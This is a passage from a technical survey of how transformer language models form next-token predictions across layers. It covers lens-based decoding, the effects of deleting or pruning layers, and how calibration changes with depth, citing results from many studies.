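A token can also reach a high rank several layers before its probability becomes high. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, collected 814 English idioms with one possible ending, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the last word of a memorised idiom climbs from a rank of about 3,000 to near the top by layer 20, while its probability is still below 0.1. The remaining layers raise the probability to more than 0.6. Switching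 off MLP neurons in early layers damaged the recall of idioms, but switching them off in upper layers did not. This is consistent with early layers retrieving the word and upper layers raising its probability.

### Frequent words in the early layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, give the most detailed account of what happens before a prediction settles. They ran GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on randomly truncated passages from English Wikipedia and decoded every layer with the tuned lens. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by token frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens, mostly function words and punctuation, make up about a quarter of the text.

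In Pythia-6.9B, those ten tokens make up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model has replaced about 80% of these early guesses with a different token. It replaces close to 100% of first-layer guesses that are outside the thousand most frequent tokens.

Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". After one layer, attention has brought in little context, and the model has not yet reached the middle MLP layers, where much of its factual knowledge is stored. With so little information, the best guess is a very common word, as it would be for a person guessing the next word of a text they couldn't see. As context accumulates, rarer and more specific words replace the common ones.

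About a fifth of first-layer guesses match the model's final prediction, and the share is similar in larger models. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in two models with 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, a learned lens ranks the final token first about 20% of the time at layer 1. The logit lens almost never does so at that layer. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because "the" is often the final token whatever came before.

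### Could the lens itself produce the frequent guesses?

In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the logit lens's top tokens in early layers come mostly from outside the thousand most frequent, the opposite of what the tuned lens shows. They attribute this to the logit lens's known failure on early states. But their finding then depends on the tuned lens, whose training gives frequent tokens more weight, so they tested whether it artificially favours those tokens.

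They first compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the model's output. The two matched closely, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. They then retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B, cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000 so that it counted about as much as a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. They also note that every layer's translator has the same training objective, yet frequent tokens dominate only in the early layers.

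These tests make a crude training artefact unlikely, but the frequent words in early layers could still come from the tuned lens rather than the model. A constant vector in the lens accounts for nearly all of the lens's advantage in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where the lens can extract little from the state, this vector could reproduce the average frequencies of tokens. Frequent words would then dominate in early layers only, and the average probabilities would match, even if the model had computed no guess. The retraining experiment is harder to explain this way, although a correction learned from similar words such as "a" might also raise the probability of "the". The safest reading is that a linear map can recover little about the next token from an early state except which tokens are common.

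### Multiple-choice questions

Gupta and colleagues found that predictions form in two phases on tasks with a fixed set of answers. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options rise to the top ranks, and the later layers determine which one ranks first. They tested four such tasks, with four solved examples in each prompt. These included MMLU, an exam-style test with options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading MMLU option keeps changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" leads on average until the last layer.

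An experiment that does not use the lens supports the division into phases. The researchers ran a model on a sentiment question and saved its state at one layer, at the position just before the answer. They then inserted this state at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question, a technique called activation patching. The other positions still held the MMLU question, so later layers could read it through attention. The model still answered with a letter after a patch in an early layer, but after a patch in a later layer it answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

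The lens gives a separate estimate of this transition, the earliest layer at which valid options fill all the top places (four for MMLU, two for SST). This estimate agreed well with the patching results in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B it was too late, because near misses such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter held some of the top places. The patching experiment shows when the state commits the model to one task's set of answers, but not when the model chooses an answer from that set. Testing this second phase would require exchanging states between two MMLU questions with different answers.

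In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report that most of the choice among answer options happens at a single layer. They applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models and looked for the layer where the eventual answer's average rank among the options improves most. Within each model, this was usually the same layer across four sets of questions, such as layer 25 of 36 in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Before that layer, accuracy was close to the 25% expected by chance. On a test of common sense, Qwen's accuracy then jumped from 26% to 87%, and it was 86% at the final layer. Llama's rose from 24% to 63% and reached 80% by the final layer, so its later layers still changed many answers.

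The form of the answer affects these numbers. On one set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 was 70% when the options were labelled with letters and 57% when they were labelled with Roman numerals. Its final accuracy, however, was slightly higher with Roman numerals (77%, compared with 72% for letters). The last layers may therefore be partly producing the right label for a choice the model has already made. In free-form answers to maths problems, the top token also stabilised around layer 25, but less distinctly.

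Accuracy may be near chance before layer 25 partly because the logit lens reads earlier states poorly. But in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) also report a sharp change when using interventions. The model shifts abruptly from processing context to forming the prediction, while the geometry of the states changes more gradually.

### Facts that take several tokens

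In their second case study, Gupta and colleagues tested facts such as the location of the Statue of Liberty, where the answer, "New York City", takes several tokens. For correct answers, they recorded the layer at which each token first became the top prediction. Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers. One-token answers became the top prediction around layer 15 on average in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama, while the first token of a longer answer did so around layer 25 in both. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Once "New York" is in the text, the model needs fewer layers to predict "City".

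Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer needs more layers than a complete short answer because the model also has to anticipate the rest of the long answer. Their results on wrong answers complicate this explanation. They used Gemini 2.5 to pick out wrong answers that were still attempts at a fact and to mark where each one ended. Later tokens again tended to appear at earlier layers than the first token, but long answers no longer needed more layers than short ones. If anticipation always took extra layers, long wrong answers should need them too. The researchers hypothesize that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort.

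### Function words and content words

In ordinary text, the layer at which a prediction forms also depends on the kind of word. Gupta and colleagues gave each model 100,000 passages per word class and sorted its predictions into determiners, prepositions, punctuation, adjectives, verbs and nouns. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, and content words closer to layer 20. The DoLa paper, which introduces a decoding method that contrasts layers, reports a related difference between names and function words in LLaMA-7B.

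First arrival is a lenient test for function words because, in early layers, the tuned lens ranks a common token first at most positions. If the model's final choice is "the", an early match may be a coincidence. Prediction depth is stricter because the token must also stay first in every later layer. Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis using the last layer at which the token crossed each rank threshold, and found the same order of word classes. At layer 10, the top token was also almost twice as likely to match the final one for function words and punctuation as for content words, but this comparison also includes coincidental matches.

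### Later settling in newer models

In newer models, predictions often settle late. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens to measure prediction depth in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, 33% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was 85% in gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and above half in five of the six models.

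The logit lens tends to show predictions forming later than they do, so the true shares may be lower. The comparison between models also uses only nine prompts, which Hu entered as raw text without the usual chat format. This led to a lot of repetition. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 different tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, which may have helped Llama settle early, but gpt-oss-20B also reused many tokens and still settled late.

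Hu found that entropy falls in the middle of the network, before the top token is final. When GPT-2 completed idioms it had memorised, the right word ranked first long before it had much probability. The distribution can narrow before or after the top token is settled, because two or three close candidates can hold most of the probability before the final one ranks first, and a token can also rank first with a probability of 5% when the rest is spread over many others.

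### Prediction depth and the time an example takes to learn

If easy examples need fewer layers, the prediction depth could serve as a measure of difficulty. Baldock and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose states were closest to that of the image being classified, and took the most common class among them as the layer's prediction. Predictions settled in early layers for clear images and in later layers for confusing or mislabelled ones. Images whose predictions settled in early layers were also ones the network had learned early in training.

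Belrose and colleagues looked for the same link in Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints available. For each multiple-choice question, they found the iteration learned, which is the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed. They calculated the rank correlation between this step and the prediction depth in the finished model. The table shows the results for six of their eleven tasks.

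| Task | Correlation, tuned lens | Correlation, logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (physical common sense) | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
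| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

With the tuned lens, the correlation is positive on all eleven tasks, but it is weak on RTE and modest on MNLI and QNLI. Pythia's accuracy is barely above chance on QNLI, which has two possible answers, and MNLI, which has three. Where a model has not learned a task, the step at which its answer stops changing is a poor measure of difficulty. Poor accuracy doesn't fully explain the weaker correlations, though, because the correlation is fairly strong on LogiQA, where Pythia does worse than chance. The tuned lens gives a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight of the eleven tasks. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation is −0.340 with the logit lens and 0.585 with the tuned lens.

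Neither quantity depends on whether the model's answer is correct. An example counts as learned once the model's answer stops changing, even if that answer is wrong, so the correlation is between stability during training and stability across layers.

### Easy, frequent or correct?

Function words are frequent and usually easy to predict, so they can't show which of the two properties makes a token settle early. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tracked how far each layer's distribution was from the final one while GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, answered a graduate-level science question. When the answer "13" first appeared, the distribution approached the final one only in deep layers. When the model repeated "13" later in its answer, the distribution did so at an earlier layer. The token's general frequency was the same both times, but the second time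 the number was already in the text, so predictability in context matters beyond frequency. A predictable token can still settle late, though. GPT-2's copied "plasma" became readable only in the last few layers.

A prediction that settles early can still be wrong. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different parts of an image dataset and compared their answers. When the prediction for an image settled early, the networks nearly always agreed on the label. These labels were correct more often than those that settled late. But for some images, most of the networks shared a wrong label that had settled early, which can happen when an image looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

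In long written answers, more late settling can be a sign that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each question from eight reasoning-model configurations on four maths and science tests, and calculated the share of tokens whose distribution came close to the final one only in about the last 15% of layers. Answers with a larger share were more often right, with an average correlation of 0.687. The correlation was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and test, though each correlation was calculated from only five groups of answers. In one example, a correct solution of 3,725 tokens had a share of 19.0% and a wrong one of 27,724 tokens had 13.9%. Long, wandering answers may have a lower share because they contain more easy filler. The measure is also unreliable for comparing settings of the same model, since GPT-OSS-120B's share of late tokens fell and its accuracy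 rose when it reasoned at greater length.

*Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) found the opposite relation for individual tokens in models that describe images. The model's final candidates gained probability in earlier layers when the token matched the picture than when it was hallucinated, and the difference was clearest around layers 20 to 30. Both results can hold, because a model may settle on a true word sooner than on a false one in the same position, while a good solution contains more positions where the next word is hard to predict.

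Late settling also does not necessarily mean that the model reasons through more steps inside its layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers and measured how much this changed later computation, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these effects, to test whether harder problems relied more on deeper layers. In samples of 20 per level, the average was no higher for harder maths problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. By this measure, harder problems do not use deeper computation, even though Gupta and colleagues find that harder tokens become readable in later layers.

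## What removing layers shows about where predictions are finished

A lens can show that an answer is readable at layer 20, but not whether the model still needs the layers after it. Removing those layers tests this more directly, because if the model gives the same answer without a layer, the answer did not depend on that layer. Much of the evidence comes from work on pruning, in which engineers remove layers to make models smaller and faster.

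Removing layers can show different things depending on which layers still run. In a model with 80 layers, a researcher can skip layer 50 alone, so that layer 51 receives the output of layer 49, or delete layers 41 to 79 and pass the output of layer 40 straight to layer 80. The last layer still runs in both cases. Early exit after layer 40 skips the last layer too and decodes the output of layer 40 directly. A model could therefore do well without those 39 layers and still produce nonsense on early exit, if layer 80 does something essential to the output.

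### Deleting blocks of late layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for the block of $n$ layers that changes the direction of the residual stream the least, using the angular distance between the states before and after the block:

$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left( \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\|h_\ell\| \, \|h_{\ell+n}\|} \right).$$

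The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 when they are at right angles. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest average distance and joined the remaining parts. The first layer after the gap receives a vector from much earlier in the network than it did in training. To help the model adapt, they fine-tuned it briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call healing.

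Distances were usually smallest among the deep layers. Blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest distances, so Gromov and colleagues advise never deleting that layer.

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy on the exam-style test MMLU stayed nearly flat, then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's results suggest a possible reason. If a model chooses among the options mostly at one layer, accuracy would change little as the layers after it are deleted, then collapse once that layer is deleted too. In Llama-3.1-8B they located the choice at layer 18 of 32, which roughly fits the figure for Llama-2. But the two studies used different models, and Gromov and colleagues leave open why the fall is so abrupt.

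Accuracy can also stay the same when the probabilities change. In the three-token example, Canberra's final logit is 3.0 above Sydney's, which gives odds of about 20 to 1 in its favor. If one late layer supplies half of that lead, removing the layer lowers the odds to about 4.5 to 1, but Canberra still ranks first, so the model still gets the question right. The model's loss on web text is sensitive to such changes because it depends on the probability of the true next token. After healing, this loss rose slowly and steadily as the researchers removed layers, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

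Any amount of pruning lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Gromov and colleagues considered that deep layers might matter for reasoning, or might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. To separate the two explanations, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions before choosing an option. Accuracy again stayed flat over a long range of pruning, which favours the reasoning explanation. The test is weak, though, because writing out the reasoning lowered even the intact model's accuracy, from 69% to about 43%.

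### Deleting and swapping single layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers at a time in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, without fine-tuning. They compared the altered models' predictions with the original ones on a million tokens of text. When the change was away from the ends of the network, the top prediction stayed the same 72–95% of the time. Swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that neighbouring layers often don't depend on each other's output.

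The first and last layers were much more fragile than the middle ones. Without the first layer, a model spread its probability over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. Its layers are also smaller, so each deletion removes less.

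Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages:

- **Detokenization:** early layers combine the tokens of a word or name. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens.
- **Feature engineering:** the model builds up information about the context but makes little progress towards a next token.
- **Prediction ensembling:** from about the middle, many neurons jointly raise the probability of particular tokens. The number of these "prediction neurons" peaks at around 85% of the depth.
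- **Residual sharpening:** in the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it.

The researchers warn that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so an individual token may follow a different course. The third stage may also start earlier than it seems. The researchers measured progress with the logit lens and identified prediction neurons by comparing each neuron's output weights with the unembedding, and both methods can miss work done in coordinates that don't match the unembedding's.

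They attribute the robustness to "ensembling". Because of its residual connections, a transformer may behave like a collection of shallower networks whose outputs are combined, so losing one rarely changes the result. They also cite evidence of self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one. Suppose layers 20 and 24 can each supply the token "Canberra", so the answer changes only if both are deleted. Deleting one layer at a time would then make both look unimportant, although both contribute in the intact model.

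### What the second half of the network does

The layer-skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues, mostly on ten GSM8K problems, also show which later computations use a layer's output. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the model, the outputs of later layers changed little, even at the position where the change was largest. But skipping a late layer changed the next-token probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore seem to make separate adjustments to the prediction that all matter but don't build much on one another.

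Layers in the second half of the model mainly adjust the prediction for the current token. Researchers tested for effects on later tokens by skipping a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measuring the changes after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. Skipping a layer in the first half had a much larger effect, presumably because attention carries the results of those layers to later positions. Logit-lens predictions start to approach the final distribution at the same depth where the effect on later tokens fades.

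By this account, the model's second half mainly refines a prediction from information already present, though refinement can still decide the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. The account also fits the steady rise in loss after pruning, since removing one of many separate adjustments should do limited damage, much less than removing a step that others build on.

Larger models may keep this division of labour and spread it over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the states of a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to those of one with 14 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model performed similar computations in smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) likewise reports that the share of layers doing effective work stays about the same in Qwen 2.5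 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share was no higher in models trained for long written reasoning, or when models worked on harder tasks.

However, Curth and colleagues found that on their family-relation stories, models trained under fewer constraints used more layers to combine information and reached plausible answers earlier on easier tasks. A fixed depth of computation may therefore result from how most models are trained.

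### Accuracy and calibration after removing attention

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (June 2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues removed up to 16 attention blocks, one at a time, from five models with 32 or 36 layers, and measured accuracy and calibration separately on eight datasets. They left the MLP blocks in place because models depend on them far more. In earlier work that they cite, removing eight attention blocks lowered Mistral's average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight MLP blocks lowered it to 53.4%.

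The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy (school science) and SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews).

| Attention blocks removed | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, ARC-Easy | 81.5% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 78.1% | 56.4% |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 80.4% | 79.8% | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B, ARC-Easy | 83.5% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 57.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, SST-2 | 49.4% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% |

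Removing up to eight blocks usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. But stable accuracy is not always a good sign. Llama-2's score on SST-2 hardly changes because it is at chance even before any blocks are removed, and the constant 49.1% is what we would expect if the model gave every sentence the same label.

Calibration was less robust than accuracy. Tropeano and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error with ten bins and found that pruning made it worse in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On the multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy declined smoothly, calibration got worse in 14 of 15. In 30 of the 40 combinations, the calibration error also fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. The researchers suggest that small changes in the logits alter a model's confidence without changing its answer.

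The two Qwen models were a partial exception, because their calibration improved on sentiment tasks. Pruning may have narrowed the gap between their confidence and accuracy by lowering both. All these results come from a single prompt format per dataset and may not apply to removing whole layers.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, so the correct option can win even if the model would never write it unprompted. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then scored the same MMLU questions both by comparing option probabilities and by having the models write their answers. Only the loss of the first few layers did much harm when they compared probabilities, but removing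 middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially when the models had to write their answers.

Song and colleagues also found that removing individual middle or late layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B barely changed its accuracy on HellaSwag, whereas any amount of block pruning had lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on it. The two experiments used different models and removed different numbers of layers, and only one included fine-tuning afterward, so neither shows which layers the task depends on in general.

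*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the gap between choosing an answer and writing it. The study removed half of the individual weights throughout Qwen3-8B rather than whole layers, so its results don't show what happens at particular depths. It used questions in several languages that the intact model could answer both by picking from a list and by writing. The pruned model could still pick the correct answer to about 28% of them but could no longer write it. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the whole vocabulary. Asked when the Azores were discovered, for example, the intact model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century" and ranked the first token of the correct answer third.

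The model can still produce the correct answers that pruning demotes. When it always took its top token, pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When it sampled ten answers per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Smaller Qwen models more often also lost the ability to recognise the correct answer. Deleting late layers could demote answers in the same way, since those layers help set the gap between the leading tokens.

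### Why reasoning is more fragile

Long reasoning gives small errors many chances to occur. If pruning changes one token in a thousand, a one-token answer has only a 0.1% chance of changing, but a 5,000-token solution would contain about five changes on average. If those changes occurred independently, the chance of having none would be below 1%. Many changes would be harmless, but a single wrong number can make every later step wrong.

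In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of hard competition maths problems, was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Allowing more reasoning tokens still helped the model with one layer missing, but hardly helped with two or three missing. In a second model, s1.1-7B, removing just one layer did serious damage.

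The pruned models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it repeated the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least ten times. In s1.1-7B, removing the layer that changed the residual stream least raised the share of looping answers from 30% to 83%. In Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 10% to 40% after one layer was removed and to 100% after two. Changing the sampling temperature or penalising repetition did not restore the lost accuracy.

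Pruning damages arithmetic even when the answer takes only one token, so accumulated errors are not the whole explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially reduced both accuracy and the probability of the correct digit. One pruned model wrote a fluent solution to a word problem but multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Other deletions left models unable to close brackets correctly in code. The ability to summarize news articles, which requires neither skill, mostly survived.

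Removing parts of a model can also impair its ability to end an answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines reasoning models with individual weights removed, again without regard to depth. Raising the share of removed weights from 50% to 60% sharply increased the number of answers that never ended, while the share that ended with a wrong result stayed nearly flat. Some of the endless answers had already reached the correct result. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 65,000 tokens produced at most three more correct answers per setting. Ending a text is a next-token prediction, so a model can reach the right result and still fail because the token that ends the text no longer ranks first. Similarly, when Shrestha and colleagues deleted layer 24 of a Mistral model, it kept rambling after giving a valid answer.

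### What fine-tuning can restore

Fine-tuning a pruned model to repair it, known as healing, complicates the inference from pruning because it changes the model being tested. Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last. MMLU accuracy quickly dropped to near chance without healing, but with it was about as good as under the angular-distance rule. Healing was a short round of training on general web text, which was unlikely to teach the model the contents of MMLU, so the knowledge was presumably still in the remaining layers. But the original model may have used the deleted layers to turn that knowledge into an answer, and the remaining layers may have learned to do this during healing.

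Reasoning is harder to restore. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned them on answers written by the intact versions. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its performance on classification tasks but only 63% on tasks that require writing. Even when they retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K-style problems, accuracy on the GSM8K test rose only from 0.9% to 51.5% at best, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. A Qwen model's accuracy rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% when intact.

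Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with layers removed on up to 10,000 worked solutions. This almost eliminated word-for-word loops, but the models still repeated the same faulty steps in different words. Their accuracy fell further behind the intact model's as the token budget grew. The researchers leave open whether retraining on a much larger scale would help.

Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model with half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, is a partial test of whether training can make up for deleted layers. After pruning, the developers trained it on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the intact model. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, but it reached only 23.9% on GSM8K and did not recover its ability to do simple arithmetic. The developers reported stronger results after additional training on maths, code and instructions, so enough training may still replace what the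 deleted layers did.

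## Whether confidence matches accuracy at each depth

Pruning can change a model's confidence without changing its answers, as Tropeano and colleagues found. The same can happen inside an intact model, between one layer and the next. To detect it, researchers plot three curves over the layers: accuracy, average confidence and calibration error. Suppose a lens gives these results for a 32-layer model on a set of four-option questions:

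| | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 28 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 30% | 57% | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 4 |

After layer 22 the model's accuracy stops improving, but its confidence rises by another 16 points, so calibration worsens. Layers that only scaled up all the logits would have this effect. The last four layers then undo most of the rise in confidence.

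The expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, but it can be larger. If half the answers have a confidence of 90% and half 50%, and 70% of each half are right, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but the ECE is 20%.

Researchers also have to decide whether to score each layer's own top answer or the model's final answer. Suppose layer 20 gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra", the correct answer, 0.3, and the model's final answer is "Canberra". Scoring the layer's own answer gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.6, while scoring the final answer gives a right one with a confidence of 0.3. If researchers score the final answer, accuracy is the same at every layer and only confidence can change.

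### A late correction on exam questions

*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) scores each layer's own answers in four 32-layer models, using about 14,000 MMLU questions from 57 subjects. Each prompt ends with "Answer:", and the paper applies the logit lens at that position after every layer. The table shows the layers, numbered from 0 to 31, at which the curves change direction.

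| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 26 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

In all four models, the calibration error peaks around layer 27 or 28 and then falls, while accuracy hardly changes. Joshi and colleagues call this decline the confidence correction phase. Phi-2 is overconfident at the peak, and its confidence comes closer to its accuracy by the last layer.

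The timing of the rise in calibration error differs between models. In Llama-3-8B, the error starts to rise eight layers after accuracy levels off, so overconfidence does not follow directly from reaching a decision. In Llama-2-7B, the error is already rising while accuracy is still improving.

The phase is also hard to find outside MMLU. Phi-2's accuracy on four other tests, which cover grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions, improves gradually until about layer 28. Any change in calibration over those layers could therefore come from better answers. Calibration improves steadily without a peak on the film reviews, and Phi-2 is underconfident on the misconceptions.

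### A direction that changes confidence

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in Phi-2's residual stream that could account for the correction. They took the change made by each of the last three layers, scaled it to length 1, and averaged the three:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{h_i - h_{i-1}}{\|h_i - h_{i-1}\|}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \eta\, \hat c .$$

Adding a small multiple $\eta$ of this direction to the residual stream lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed on the humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on the test of misconceptions. The direction did not lie mainly in the part of the residual stream that the unembedding barely reads, where entropy neurons write.

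The experiment failed in the other three models, even though the correction phase appears in all of them. An appendix describes the direction differently, as the product of linear probes trained on calibration error, so it is not entirely clear which vector the researchers added. A comparison with random directions of the same length would help show whether this direction has a special role. Adding a vector that the unembedding ignores would lower confidence through the normalization step, as outlier dimensions do, and that alone could make an overconfident model better calibrated.

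### Languages other than English

In some languages, an earlier layer is better calibrated than the last one. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions from a version of MMLU in 15 languages and a reading test in 122 language variants. They recorded the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer.

At the output, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. Seven of the eight model families were better calibrated in English. The exception, Olmo3, was poorly calibrated in English too. The gap between English and the other languages was only 1.6 points in Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, and 5.5 points in Qwen2.5, whose training text covers 29.

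In English, Llama's calibration error fell steadily through to the last layer. In nearly all other languages, it reached its minimum earlier, at layer 24 of 32 or later, and then rose again. Taking confidence from layer 29 instead of the last layer reduced the error by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi. Aya, a multilingual model, showed the same pattern from layer 26, as did a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

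Zhou and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, while the last layers adapt it to mostly English output. This fits their data, but they did not test it by intervention. Another possibility is that Llama's last layers lower confidence in every language, which corrects it in English but lowers it too far in other languages, where Llama's average confidence was 34.5% and its accuracy 41.2%. Aya doesn't fit this account, because it ends up overconfident in every language.

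The answer format probably explains part of the difference. Mistral's accuracy in Bengali was 0.1%, far below chance, so its top token must usually have been something other than one of the four letters. A low probability for a letter can therefore mean that the model put more probability on another form of answer. With other formats, Llama's ECE was still lower in English than in other languages, but by much less. It was 20.1% in English and 27.0% elsewhere when the researchers scored the full text of each option, on a smaller sample, and 6.7% and 12.2% when they let the model write its answer.

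### Choosing and combining layers

Zhou and colleagues used these results to build better confidence estimates. One method takes confidence from the single layer with the lowest average error across languages. Another averages the distributions of all "good layers", which are those better calibrated than the final layer. Their main method, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), selects the good layers separately for each language. None of these methods changes the model's answer. They also combined these methods with isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to fit a rising curve that maps raw confidence to observed accuracy.

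| Source of confidence | ECE, Llama-3.1-8B | ECE, Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 24.4% |
| Last layer with isotonic regression | 20.2% | 9.2% |
| Best single layer | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| Average of good layers | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| LACE | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1% | 3.5% |

For Aya, isotonic regression on the last layer alone does better than LACE alone. The method in the final row also has an advantage because it fits a separate curve for each language, while the last-layer version uses one curve for all languages. A fairer test of the intermediate layers would also fit a separate curve for each language on the last layer.

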